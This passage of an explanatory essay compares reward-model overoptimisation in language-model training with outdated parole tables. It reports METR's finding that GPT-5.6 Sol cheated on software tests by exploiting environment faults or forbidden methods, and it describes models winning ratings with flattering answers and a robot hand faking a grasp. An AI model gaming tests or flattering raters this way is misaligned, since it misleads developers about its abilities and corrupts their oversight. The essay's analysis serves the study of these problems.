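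Limiting how far the language model can move from its starting point also had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. Wang and colleagues credit such a penalty with preventing a collapse in their experiment, but Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from adding one.

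### Rewards that a program can check

Some evidence suggests that checkable rewards, unlike reward models, don't encourage a superficial style. Wang and colleagues examined successive versions of three open language models. Heavy formatting became more common when developers trained the models on preferences, but it neither increased nor decreased in the final stage, which used checkable rewards. However, formatting is only one of the habits that preference training can encourage.

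But a system can pass a check without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for software tasks that the model can complete half of the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a solution as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids.

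| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three are for the same model on the same tests. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measure of what the model can do. It judged, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing systems.

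The post doesn't show that training on checkable rewards caused the cheating, and METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often it happens. But a developer who rewarded every passed test would also have rewarded the cheating, so the definition of success matters here as much as it does in parole. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

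### How this differs from a rule going out of date

A parole table can go out of date even if no prisoner has heard of it. Suppose 30% of people with a certain score used to reoffend, but a better job market reduces this to 20%. The table now overstates their risk by 10 percentage points. If the job market had worsened instead, the table would have understated their risk.

Training favours answers because they score highly, so the answers it makes more common tend to be ones that the reward model overrates. This shift in answers can happen within a single training run, while the users and their questions stay the same.

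A developer can distinguish the two problems by keeping some of the original language model's answers. If the reward model's scores still match people's judgements of those answers but not of the newly trained model's, optimisation is the likely cause. If the scores no longer match people's judgements of either set, the reward model has gone out of date, perhaps because users now expect something different from an answer.

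New data can correct a parole table, and the correction lasts until the population changes again. But when a reward model is retrained, the system being trained immediately starts optimising against the new version, which may be why some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

### People as targets

A defender of reward models could reply that human raters can be gamed too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A language model can similarly win higher ratings with longer or more flattering answers, because raters tend to like them.

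Human raters can be exploited too, but that doesn't show that they are as easy to exploit as models. A person who sees the same trick repeatedly can become suspicious, whereas a fixed reward model gives it the same high score every time. Paying people to score millions of answers is also too expensive, which limits how hard anyone can optimise against them directly. However, a tired rater may miss an error that a good reward model would catch.

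A direct comparison would require training one language model on people's ratings and another on a reward model's, with equal optimisation pressure, and then scoring both against an outcome that came from neither the people nor the reward model. The experiments with gold models can't settle the question because they use a model in place of human raters.

Reward models learn from human ratings, so they can pick up the raters' biases as well as make errors of their own. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of true quality, a bias the raters share and the model's own error, all independent and standard normal. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average quality of 1.45, and the raters' bias adds another 1.45 to its score on average. If fresh labels removed all of the model's own error, both averages would rise to 1.77. The answers would be better, but people would also overrate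 them by more.
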